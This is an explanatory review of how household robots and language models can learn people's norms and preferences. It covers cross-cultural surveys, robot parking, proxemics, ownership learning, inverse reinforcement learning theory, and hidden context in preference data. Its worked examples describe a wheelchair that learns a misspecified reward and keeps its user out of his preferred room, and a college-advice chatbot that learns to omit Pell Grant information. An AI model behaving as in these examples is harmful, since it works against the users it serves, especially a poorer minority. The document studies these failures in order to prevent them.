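Nearly everyone in each of the seven societies condemned theft and wife-beating when they happened nearby, but participants in all seven were more lenient about such acts in distant places. The reverse mistake would be to take that leniency as evidence that these rules are local. The evidence that the societies agree comes from asking people in each one, and asking Californians about the other six could not have replaced it.

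People's reasons for objecting to an act may be a better guide than their verdicts to whether people elsewhere would object. The studies of moral judgement across cultures suggest that others are fairly likely to object if the reason is that the act causes pain or takes another person's property. But the people in Bhubaneswar also gave a reason based on harm, and it would not persuade anyone who does not share their beliefs about fish and the spirits of dead husbands.

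People's answers about where a rule applies are more useful for predicting their own reactions than for predicting what people elsewhere think. If a woman says that eating dogs is wrong only where people keep them as pets, she may not mind seeing dog on a menu abroad, while someone who thinks it is wrong everywhere probably will. A system helping either of them in a new country could use that answer, but it would still have to ask the people who live there what they think.

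## What people want household robots to do

The surveys of everyday norms asked about human conduct, and people may not want a robot to follow the same rules as a guest or a relative. A robot may also have to make decisions that those surveys did not cover, such as whether to enter an occupied bathroom or whether to tell an investigator about an accident it has witnessed. Researchers have therefore asked people what a robot should do in such cases.

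### Conflicting norms in the United States and China

In *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China online. Each participant read 15 scenarios in which a robot could not satisfy every norm at once, for example because protecting its owner's safety would invade the owner's privacy. Participants rated each of two or three possible actions separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of several or none.

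The researchers also varied the details at random. In a scenario about a dinner guest with a food allergy, the allergy was slight or severe, the guests were friends or family, and the owner or the robot served the dish, which makes eight versions. If people answer differently when the allergy is severe, the cause is probably the severity and not differences between the people who read each version.

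The paper reports the six scenarios that the researchers chose as the most informative. The table gives average ratings for five of them. The last column shows the share of the variation in ratings that a participant's country accounts for.

| Scenario and action | United States | China | Explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: keep to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4% |
| Hallway: move aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 | 9% |
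| Groceries: ask the owner how to pay | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5% |
| Groceries: look in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 | 4% |
| Allergy: interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 6% |
| Allergy: do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39% |
| Outfit: judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 5% |
| Outfit: be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10% |
| Emergency: enter the room at once | 5.35 | 4.56 | 4% |
| Emergency: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 2% |

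The two groups agreed on the best action in three of these scenarios. In the hallway, where a robot that has learned to keep right meets someone coming towards it on the same side, both groups wanted the robot to give way. Both were also less willing to let it hold its course when the person was elderly or disabled. When the robot was ordering groceries without knowing how to pay, both wanted it to ask. At dinner, both gave their highest rating to discreetly telling only the owner about the allergy, an action not listed in the table.

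Even where the two groups agreed, the Americans had stronger preferences. They rated moving aside almost 3 points above keeping right, while the Chinese participants rated it 1.3 points higher. Part of this difference could come from how people use the scale, since the Chinese averages in the table range from 3.34 to 5.35 and the American ones from 1.66 to 5.97.

When someone asked the robot to judge an outfit, the Americans preferred honesty and the Chinese participants preferred tact. As with the trolley cases, differences in how people use the scale cannot easily explain a change in which option they prefer. But the Chinese participants' preference depended on whose outfit it was. They rated tact well above honesty for the owner (5.40 against 4.16) and for a friend of the owner (5.63 against 4.20), but preferred honesty for a stranger (5.61 against 4.47). The relationship made no significant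 difference to the Americans. A robot that learned from conversations with its owner that people in China prefer tact would therefore wrongly apply that preference to strangers.

The reversal in the emergency scenario is less convincing. The Americans clearly preferred the robot to come straight in, but the Chinese participants preferred knocking by only 0.23 points, which could be chance. The emergency was either a fire or a burst pipe, and participants were more willing to have the robot enter at once in a fire. The paper does not report this effect separately for each country, so the results are not enough to conclude that Chinese users want a robot to knock during a fire.

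The American participants cared more than the Chinese participants about a robot's honesty when the subject was clothes, but less when it was an accident. In the sixth scenario, someone is investigating an accident that the robot witnessed. Participants as a whole most wanted the robot to give evidence only on its owner's instructions (5.40), followed by always telling the truth (4.71) and giving only evidence that helps the owner (3.95). The Americans rated "always tell the truth" at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible for the accident and 3.99 when the owner was. Both figures are below the overall average, so the Chinese average must be above it, although the paper's discussion lists this option among those that Americans rated higher.

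### A guest with an allergy

By far the largest gap in the table is for doing nothing about the allergy, which the Americans rated 1.66 and the Chinese participants 4.21. The survey presented this option as a matter of table manners, so the Chinese participants seem to have put manners above a guest's safety.

Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. Two people may care equally about the guest and still rate silence very differently if one thinks an allergy causes an itchy mouth and the other thinks it can kill. The dispute over the widow who eats fish had the same structure.

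The two explanations lead to different behaviour in other situations. If Chinese users give manners more weight than safety, a robot in China should also hesitate to interrupt dinner to say that the chicken is undercooked. If they instead think allergies are mild, it should speak up about the chicken as readily as it would in the United States. It might also tell its owner how dangerous the allergy is.

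The researchers do not report measuring how dangerous participants thought the allergy was, so their explanation is plausible but untested. They could test it by telling half the participants in each country that the guest could die within minutes. If the gap between the countries closed among those participants, it came mostly from different factual beliefs about the danger. Comparing only the people who read about a severe allergy would be a start, but "severe" may suggest something worse to American readers than to Chinese readers.

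Age and gender could also explain the differences between the groups, because the comparisons between countries do not separate them from nationality. The Americans were 41 years old on average and about half were women, while the Chinese participants were 31 on average and 64% were women. Li and colleagues connect some of the results to China's tighter norms and its concern with face, but with only two countries, any other difference between them could explain the results equally well. The trolley studies also showed that neither country can be assumed to represent its region.

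Country accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any rating in the table, apart from the answer about doing nothing. A robot could therefore predict rather little about what its owner wants from the owner's nationality alone.

### Which robot for which task

Preferences also depend on the task. Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025), in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, showed 76 people in the United States and Britain AI-generated pictures of robots helping older people with eight tasks. For each task, one picture showed a humanoid and another showed a special-purpose machine, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. In the first of two studies, 40 people said which they would rather have in their home:

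| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medications | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |

When asked for their general preference, 15 people chose one humanoid and 18 chose a set of special-purpose machines. These answers would be a poor guide to particular tasks, since nearly three times as many people chose the humanoid for dressing as for vacuuming.

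Some of these choices, however, may be about the machine in the picture rather than the task, and would change with a better design. The special-purpose machines for the last four tasks resemble products people can already buy, while those for dressing, cooking and laundry are still research projects. The picture of the cooking machine also included a sharp utensil, which one participant found a little scary.

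The reasons people gave may apply more widely than their choices. Many feared that a humanoid carrying someone downstairs would trip, malfunction or run out of battery, and they would presumably have similar fears about one lifting them out of the bath. Others said the humanoid's blank, dark face reminded them of a security camera.

The 36 people in the second study also said whether they would rather have a human do each task. For eating, dressing and cooking, they tended to prefer a human to either robot. A system that learned only from choices between two robots would infer that people like humanoids for dressing, when many of them would rather have a person.

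People's reactions to imagined robots are a weak basis for predicting how they will feel about real ones. The researchers told participants to assume that the robots were extensively tested and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and several participants gave this as a reason for trusting them. Radka and colleagues also doubt that people can tell from a picture how they would feel with a six-foot metal machine in the room. At a workshop on caregiving robots, they asked a panel of six people with disabilities, who already use robots for help at home, whether they would want a humanoid to assist them, and all six said no. The sample is tiny, but these six people know what it is like to need help getting dressed, and most of the online participants probably do not. The Chinese and American ratings have the same weakness, since few if any of those participants can have had a robot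 enter their bathroom without warning.

### Where a robot may go, and who decides

Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* by studying people who had lived with a robot. Their 84 participants, all employees of a technology company, had each kept Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled robot, at home for at least two weeks. They marked good and bad places for it to wait on a floor plan of their own home. Of the 47,618 possible spots, they marked 42% as bad and 23% as good, and left the rest unmarked.

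The researchers trained a model to predict these marks from the walls, furniture and free space around each spot. It worked best when it used a square about 3.2 metres wide, and worse when the square was twice as wide. Overall, it predicted users' marks better than an older method that only kept the robot out of likely walking paths, though the spots it chose in each room were only slightly better.

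Bryant and colleagues then looked at places where the new model had done better and found patterns that recurred in several homes. Users disliked having the robot wait in hallways, even those wide enough for a person to get past easily. They sometimes also marked dead ends, such as nooks and bathrooms, and short passages between rooms as bad. These are good candidates for preferences that hold from one home to another. But the researchers picked the examples by hand, so it is unclear how many households share each preference.

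Some preferences differed between users. One wanted the robot against a wall, where nobody would trip over it. Another liked to see it in the open when people were around, and did not mind it in the middle of the room. Each participant marked only a floor plan of their own home, so we cannot tell whether these two people have different tastes or just different living rooms. Researchers could test this by asking several people to mark the same floor plan.

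People who share a home do not always agree about a robot, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*. They invited 36 people from 15 American households to a laboratory furnished as a living room. There the participants met a mobile robot that a researcher openly controlled, and marked on a plan of their home where it could go. One 19-year-old ruled out charging the robot in the living room because his father was always there and would not like it. A mother suggested sending the robot to check on her 11-year-old daughter, who replied that she would tell it to turn off.

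In a case like that, the family has no single preference for the robot to learn. Even a perfect record of what the mother and daughter each want would not settle whose command the robot should obey.

Participants agreed more about general aims. Every household wanted to control when the robot collected data, and most participants wanted it to tell them when it was recording. They disagreed about how it should do so. Some wanted a discreet light or symbol, while others preferred a spoken announcement, even an intrusive one.

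Rules about rooms also had unstated exceptions. Several households that had not wanted a robot in the bedroom or bathroom reconsidered when they imagined it cleaning there. A robot that had recorded only their first answer would stay out of rooms where they might welcome its help. The study included only 15 households, most of them white and well educated, so it can show that such disagreements and exceptions exist but not how common they are.

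### How close a robot may come

How close people stand to one another varies by culture. Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) tested whether the same is true of how close people stand to robots in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*. They asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to imagine joining a conversation with two humanoid robots, each 56 cm tall. On average, the Arab participants stood 66 cm from the robots and the German participants stood 86 cm away, which is consistent with research on human conversation.

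The participants also decided how far apart the two robots should stand, and the groups hardly differed. With only the robots in the conversation, the Arab participants placed them 40 cm apart and the Germans 42 cm. When the participant joined in, the distances were 60 cm and 59 cm. People seem to have applied their culture's distance rule to themselves but not to the robots, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 12. In a follow-up, the robots walked up to participants and stopped at the "Arab" or the "German" distance, but the results were inconclusive, so the study is better evidence about where people choose to stand than about where they want a robot to stop.

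These distances may not apply to other robots either. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), comfortable distances vary with a robot's size, direction of movement, facial expressions and social role, and people often want more space around taller or more human-like robots. A distance measured with a knee-high robot is therefore a poor guide for a humanoid as tall as its owner.

Comfort also changes with experience. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes earlier research in which people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions, after which their preferences stayed fairly steady. Researchers who run only one session can therefore mistake unfamiliarity for a lasting preference. Several people in the household privacy study had grown more comfortable with the robot by the end of their visit, and most expected their preferences to change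 further if they lived with one. Astro's users had two weeks, which was probably enough to get past the first adjustment. But parents in the privacy study expected to change the rules as their children grew up, which a trial of a few weeks cannot capture.

### Teaching a robot the rules of a room or an owner

Some early systems tied each rule to a kind of room. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. In each place, Pepper could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do, and the experimenter typed the answers. It learned, for example, that it could talk loudly in kitchens but not in the other rooms, and that it should not use its camera in bathrooms.

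The experimenter told Pepper that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second. Pepper stored rules by type of room, so it became unsure about libraries in general and could not record that the two libraries had different rules. The experimenter based the answers on earlier research, so the study shows how a robot can store such rules but not what people who use those rooms want.

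Other rules depend on who owns an object. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) imagine a robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why it should not pick it up. Their system stores general rules separately from its estimates of who owns what. If someone forbids it to throw an object away, it can also infer that the object probably has an owner.

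In a simulation with 20 blocks and three people, the system had to throw away everything the rules allowed, while learning those rules from corrections. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed it could throw everything away. A robot could reuse the rule against discarding other people's belongings in another home, but not the list of who owns what. Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot, though not in a home.

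More recent systems focus on learning facts about each home. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that infers ownership by observing people and objects over a long period, and revises its conclusions when an object changes owners. In *Whose Is This?* (2026), a language model estimates who owns each object from background information about the users and a record of who has used the object, allowing for the possibility that someone only borrowed it. The robot asks a question only when the estimate is uncertain.

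In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. While the user is pouring coffee, for instance, the robot can ask whose cup it is and what they usually drink from it. In a simulated home, 18 people compared this with being questioned after the task and with deciding for themselves what to teach. Eleven liked being questioned during the task best, but some participants preferred to finish what they were doing before answering. A robot would therefore also have to learn when each user is willing to be asked.

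## What behaviour in one setting can and cannot reveal

A robot that can ask people only a few questions has to learn the rest of their preferences by watching them, for example by inferring a reward from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). Researchers have proved when a reward inferred this way still works in new settings and when it doesn't, usually under the strong assumption that the robot knows how people turn preferences into choices. Even under that assumption, behaviour in one setting is rarely enough to determine what a person wants.

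In this research, the *expert* is the person the robot watches, and an *environment* is the part of a context that determines which actions are possible and what they lead to. The expert tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward is worth 90% as much if it comes one step later and 81% as much two steps later.

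### Two rewards that explain the same behaviour

Suppose Ben lives in a flat with a kitchen, a dining room and a door between them. At each step he can stay where he is or try the door. He likes the dining room, so he gets a reward of 1 for each step he starts there and nothing for steps he starts in the kitchen. He therefore goes to the dining room and stays.

His electric wheelchair learns from his behaviour, so that it can later take him where he wants to be. It infers that Ben loves going into the dining room, hates leaving it and doesn't care about being there:

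| | Ben's true reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: stay | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen: try the door | 0 | 9 |
| Dining room: stay | 1 | 0 |
| Dining room: try the door | 1 | −9 |

These rewards predict the same behaviour, though they look quite different. If Ben starts in the kitchen, goes next door and stays, his true rewards add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is 9. The inferred reward gives him 9 straight away. The two totals are equal for every plan that starts in the kitchen, and the inferred total is 10 lower for every plan that starts in the dining room. So from either room, the same plan is best, by the same margin.

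The inferred reward is an example of *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential is 10 for the dining room and 0 for the kitchen. Entering the dining room adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 10, and staying there changes the reward by 9 − 10 = −1. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. The 10 could have been any number, so infinitely many rewards fit what Ben does. In a larger environment, the potential of every state can be chosen freely in the same way.

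The two rewards lead to different behaviour once Ben moves to a flat where the door opens only from the dining-room side. If the wheelchair tries the door from the kitchen, it stays in the kitchen but earns 9 at every step, for a total of 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. In the dining room, staying earns 0, while leaving earns −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72. The wheelchair therefore takes Ben out of the dining room, where he likes to be, and keeps trying the door from the kitchen for ever.

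The mistake was to attach the 9 to trying the door rather than to arriving. In the first flat the door always opened, so trying it and arriving always went together. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that potential shaping stays harmless in a new environment if the reward depends on where the person ends up and the discount factor doesn't change. But behaviour may not reveal how the reward depends on the outcome. In one of their examples, someone walks on a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she is equally likely to land on the square to her right, the one above it or the one below it. One reward function could give 1 for each of these squares. Another could give 2 for each of the two diagonal squares and −1 for the one straight to the right, which also averages 1. With matching penalties for going left,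 both explain the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, she would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

A change in patience can cause a similar error. Suppose a route has two legs, and the inferred reward is 90 too high for the first and 100 too low for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the errors cancel. With a discount factor of 0.8, the second error counts for only 80, so the route looks 10 better than it is.

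Skalse and Abate prove that some rewards that fit the observed behaviour perfectly are as wrong as a reward can be after even a tiny change in the environment or the discount factor. This is a worst-case result, and a system that favours simple rewards may avoid such rewards if what people want is simple. If the environment and discount factor stay the same, then under standard models of noisy choice it does not matter which of the fitting rewards the system picks, because they all rank every plan in the same order.

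### What a second environment adds

In the new flat, Ben would stay in the dining room, but the inferred reward predicts that he would leave, so watching him there is enough to reject that reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments are enough to determine the reward. The test assumes that the experts in both environments have the same reward and take better actions more often than worse ones, so that how often they choose each action shows how much better it is.

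Each environment on its own leaves one free number per state. Both have to produce the same reward, which gives an equation for every combination of a state and an action. Two environments settle the reward if these equations fix all the free numbers except one. The last one only adds a constant to every reward, which never affects behaviour. As a formula, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_m} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

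Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the actions, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors. The matrices $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ give the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$ in the first and second environments. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows.

Ben's two flats have two states, so the rank has to be 3. The rows below are for staying in the kitchen, staying in the dining room, trying the door from the kitchen and trying it from the dining room. The first two columns belong to the old flat and the last two to the new one:

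$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fourth row equals 10 times the second minus 9 times the first, and the first three rows are independent. The rank is therefore 3, so the two flats together determine Ben's reward. Watching him for longer in the old flat would not have helped, because pairing that flat with itself gives a rank of only 2.

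Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to determine an expert's reward when the environment has an *exogenous* variable, one that changes regardless of what the expert does or what else happens, such as the weather. Ben can't make it sunny, so his behaviour will never show how much he enjoys sunshine for its own sake. That gap may not matter for a wheelchair, which can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts leads to the best behaviour in a particular third environment even though the reward remains uncertain.

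In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the agent. They describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to one square of a maze and passes a second square on the way. Moving the walls reveals whether the second square is worth nothing or a little to the agent. A further change shows how the two squares compare, with the agent going to the second when it is at most four steps away and the first is at least 11.

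If the learner can make any action lead anywhere, it needs very few environments. It first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so 1,000 states take 10 rounds, and finding the worst takes another 10. In every other state, the learner then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. It adjusts the odds after each answer, and about seven rounds determine every reward to within 1% of the range, for a total of fewer than 30 environments. The number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

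Nobody can rebuild a home this freely. The method also assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly and that rewards depend only on the state. People's answers about gambles depend on how the question is asked, as preference reversals show. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh's learner could only move the walls of a 100-square maze, where each square had a reward from 0 to 10. Across many mazes and settings, the best result from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square. The evidence for using several environments is therefore stronger than the evidence that 30 would be enough for a person.

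### Why limited data can still mislead

The rank condition assumes that the system knows exactly how often the expert takes each action, but in practice the system has a limited number of observations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which limited data can lead the system to infer the exact opposite of what the expert wants.

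Their example has two states and two actions, which could stand for a cold or warm room and two thermostat settings. The expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in the warm room. The system infers a reward of −1 instead. It has watched experts with the same true reward in two homes, and then has to act in a third:

- In the first home, the thermostat does nothing. The room is cold at the next step with a probability of 75%, whatever the expert does.
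- In the second, the room is cold at the next step with a probability of 25%. If it is cold already, one setting makes it slightly more likely to stay cold.
- In the third, one setting keeps a cold room cold, and the other makes it warm for good.

In the first home, the expert has no reason to prefer either setting, so their choices are consistent with liking cold or liking warmth. In the second, suppose the worse setting adds one percentage point to the chance of staying cold. Over 1,000 steps in the cold, someone who likes warmth would choose the better setting about 502 times, and someone who likes cold would choose it about 498 times. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 16. The two homes satisfy the rank condition because the setting has some effect, but the system would need an enormous amount of data to tell the two preferences apart.

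In the third home the mistake is expensive. At each step in the cold, a system with the inferred reward keeps the room cold about 96% of the time. The expert would do so about 21% of the time, since the model assumes some randomness in every choice. Measured by the true reward, the system loses 4.81 points out of a possible 16 or so. (The formula printed in the paper describes a slightly different third home, but the reported loss matches this one.)

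Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's remedy is to learn from environments that differ enough. With two states, the rewards that one environment cannot tell apart form a line, if constants are ignored. Two environments give two lines, and the true reward lies where they cross. The rank condition only requires the lines to cross. If they are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. In larger environments the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, but there is still an angle $\theta$ that measures how different they are, and

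$$\text{loss in any new environment} \le \frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the experts' behaviour falls short of the best possible under the inferred reward, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times worse. $C$ also tends to be large, so the guarantee requires an extremely good fit. In a test on a simulated grid with wind, one expert had a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then worked better in new environments, including one with a south wind.

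Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in one environment works reasonably well in very similar ones, assuming a limit on how large rewards can be. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result about tiny changes, which allows potentials of any size, because a big enough potential can turn a tiny change into a serious error. For a system that moves between similar homes, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result is probably the better guide, as long as extreme rewards are implausible.

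Which home the system learns in matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward taught in the first works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves ambiguities that can cause failures in the first. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the system choose where to watch an expert. It observes the expert in every available environment until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then returns to whichever environment would reduce its uncertainty most. In their experiments, this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

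Picking better environments does not help if the system has the wrong model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate show that under the standard models of noisy choice, a system can misjudge how noisy the person is and still rank every plan correctly, but any other kind of mistake can make it rank some plans wrongly. The studies that inferred risk aversion from insurance choices had a similar weakness.

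### When the data pool people who disagree

Systems that learn from comparisons usually combine answers from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the effects of *hidden context*, which is anything that affected those answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered, which instructions they had or what day it was.

Suppose a robot must greet visitors with a handshake, a nod or a bow. People in 60% of homes rank the handshake first, the nod second and the bow last, and people in the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The developers collect comparisons from all the homes without recording which home each came from, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the combined data.

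Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model will rank the options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random. Adding up the probabilities instead of averaging them gives the same order:

| | Against handshake | Against nod | Against bow | Total |
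|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Nod | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Bow | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |

The fitted scores are about 0.27 for the handshake and 0 and −0.27 for the other two greetings, which look like a mild preference for handshakes that everyone shares. The robot therefore offers a handshake everywhere, although it is the worst greeting in 40% of homes. More comparisons from the same mix of homes would only make these estimates more precise. If the developers had recruited 60% of the homes from the group that ranks handshakes last, the robot would bow.

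The Borda count can reject the majority's favourite. Suppose the 40% instead rank the nod first, the bow second and the handshake last. The nod then scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and beats the handshake's 1.2, though 60% of homes prefer the handshake to the nod. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a tendency to pick compromises over options that divide people. But the divisive handshake won in the original example, so this tendency does not reliably protect minorities.

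The result also depends on which options people compare. If the developers had asked only about handshakes and nods, the handshake would have won in both examples. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that this kind of training recovers the majority's choice for a single pair in a fixed context. The training follows the Borda rule once the data combine different pairs and contexts.

People can exploit this. The homes that really prefer bows could claim to like nods best, and the robot would then nod, which they prefer to a handshake.

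Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Suppose both groups value their favourite at 10, the nod at 9 and their last choice at 0. The averages are then 6 for the handshake, 9 for the nod and 4 for the bow, so the nod is best. If both groups value the nod at only 1, its average falls to 1 and the handshake is best. People would make the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data.

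The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American school students on paying for college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the poorer minority to save the other students a little time.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it only adds random variation, with the same distribution for every option, the model still ranks the options by their average benefit. A rater's passing lapse of attention may have this effect, but a custom that makes handshakes rude does not, because it counts against one option in particular.

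A system can sometimes detect that its inputs leave out a relevant circumstance. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a spread of scores for each chatbot answer instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ratings. When it was trained on both without being told which was which, the answers explained only 53%. This drop is a useful warning sign, but it does not identify the missing circumstance. Developers would still have to discover that it was the raters' instructions, or the home in the greeting example, before they could give it to the model as an input.

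### Different homes or different wishes?

Inverse reinforcement learning can run into the same problem when the experts are different people. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every expert has "the same unrevealed reward", as do Rolland and colleagues and Villin and colleagues. This assumption is reasonable if one person demonstrates a task in several places, but it is in doubt when the demonstrations come from families in different cultures.

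In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine data from agents with different rewards, assuming that all the rewards are built from a small number of shared components. But their agents all act in the same environment, whereas a family in Seoul and a family in Chicago may differ in both their homes and their wishes. If we observe each family only in its own home, we cannot separate the effect of their homes on their behaviour from the effect of their wishes.

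The system can check whether any single reward fits both families. If none does, even with plenty of data, either the families want different things or the system has the wrong model of how they choose. A good fit is much weaker evidence that they want the same thing. If the family with the useless thermostat likes warmth and the one whose thermostat barely works likes the cold, a single reward for either warmth or cold would fit both families' behaviour almost perfectly. To separate the families' preferences from the effects of their homes, the system would have to watch the same family in different homes, or different families in the same home, with working thermostats.

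## What language-model preference datasets show

Developers of language models can easily put people from several countries in the same situation, which is hard to do with families and their homes. They show everyone the same prompt and answers, and ask each person which answer is best.

In most preference datasets, a rater types a prompt, one or more models write answers, and the rater picks one. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset contains 169,352 such comparisons by 115 people, all in English. It does not record who made each choice, so the rater is part of the hidden context. Newer datasets record who the raters are.

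### PRISM

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model, then held about six conversations with models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community. At the start of each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

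The ranking of the models changed with the topic and with the participants' region. Zephyr-7B did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-7B gained seven places among participants from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. These models are long out of date, but the instability is still informative. Some of it is noise, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

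No model suited most people. Even the model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. In the United States, compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked slightly better but non-white participants liked less.

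Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two people's scores could come from their questions. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel. To check whether the questions explained the differences, the researchers compared people who had asked almost the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed among people who asked matching questions.

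The survey also allows a comparison between what people say they want and what they choose. Before the conversations, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether answers should reflect their own values, which averaged 54. After each conversation, they rated their reasons for choosing the winning model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers. The researchers suggest that the topic, the models on offer or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation.

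### When all the answers are alike

Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a rater is shown four answers and all are secular, their choice cannot show which kind they prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and show that the problem is common.

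The researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. When the researchers drew four answers independently from the same model, the four included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

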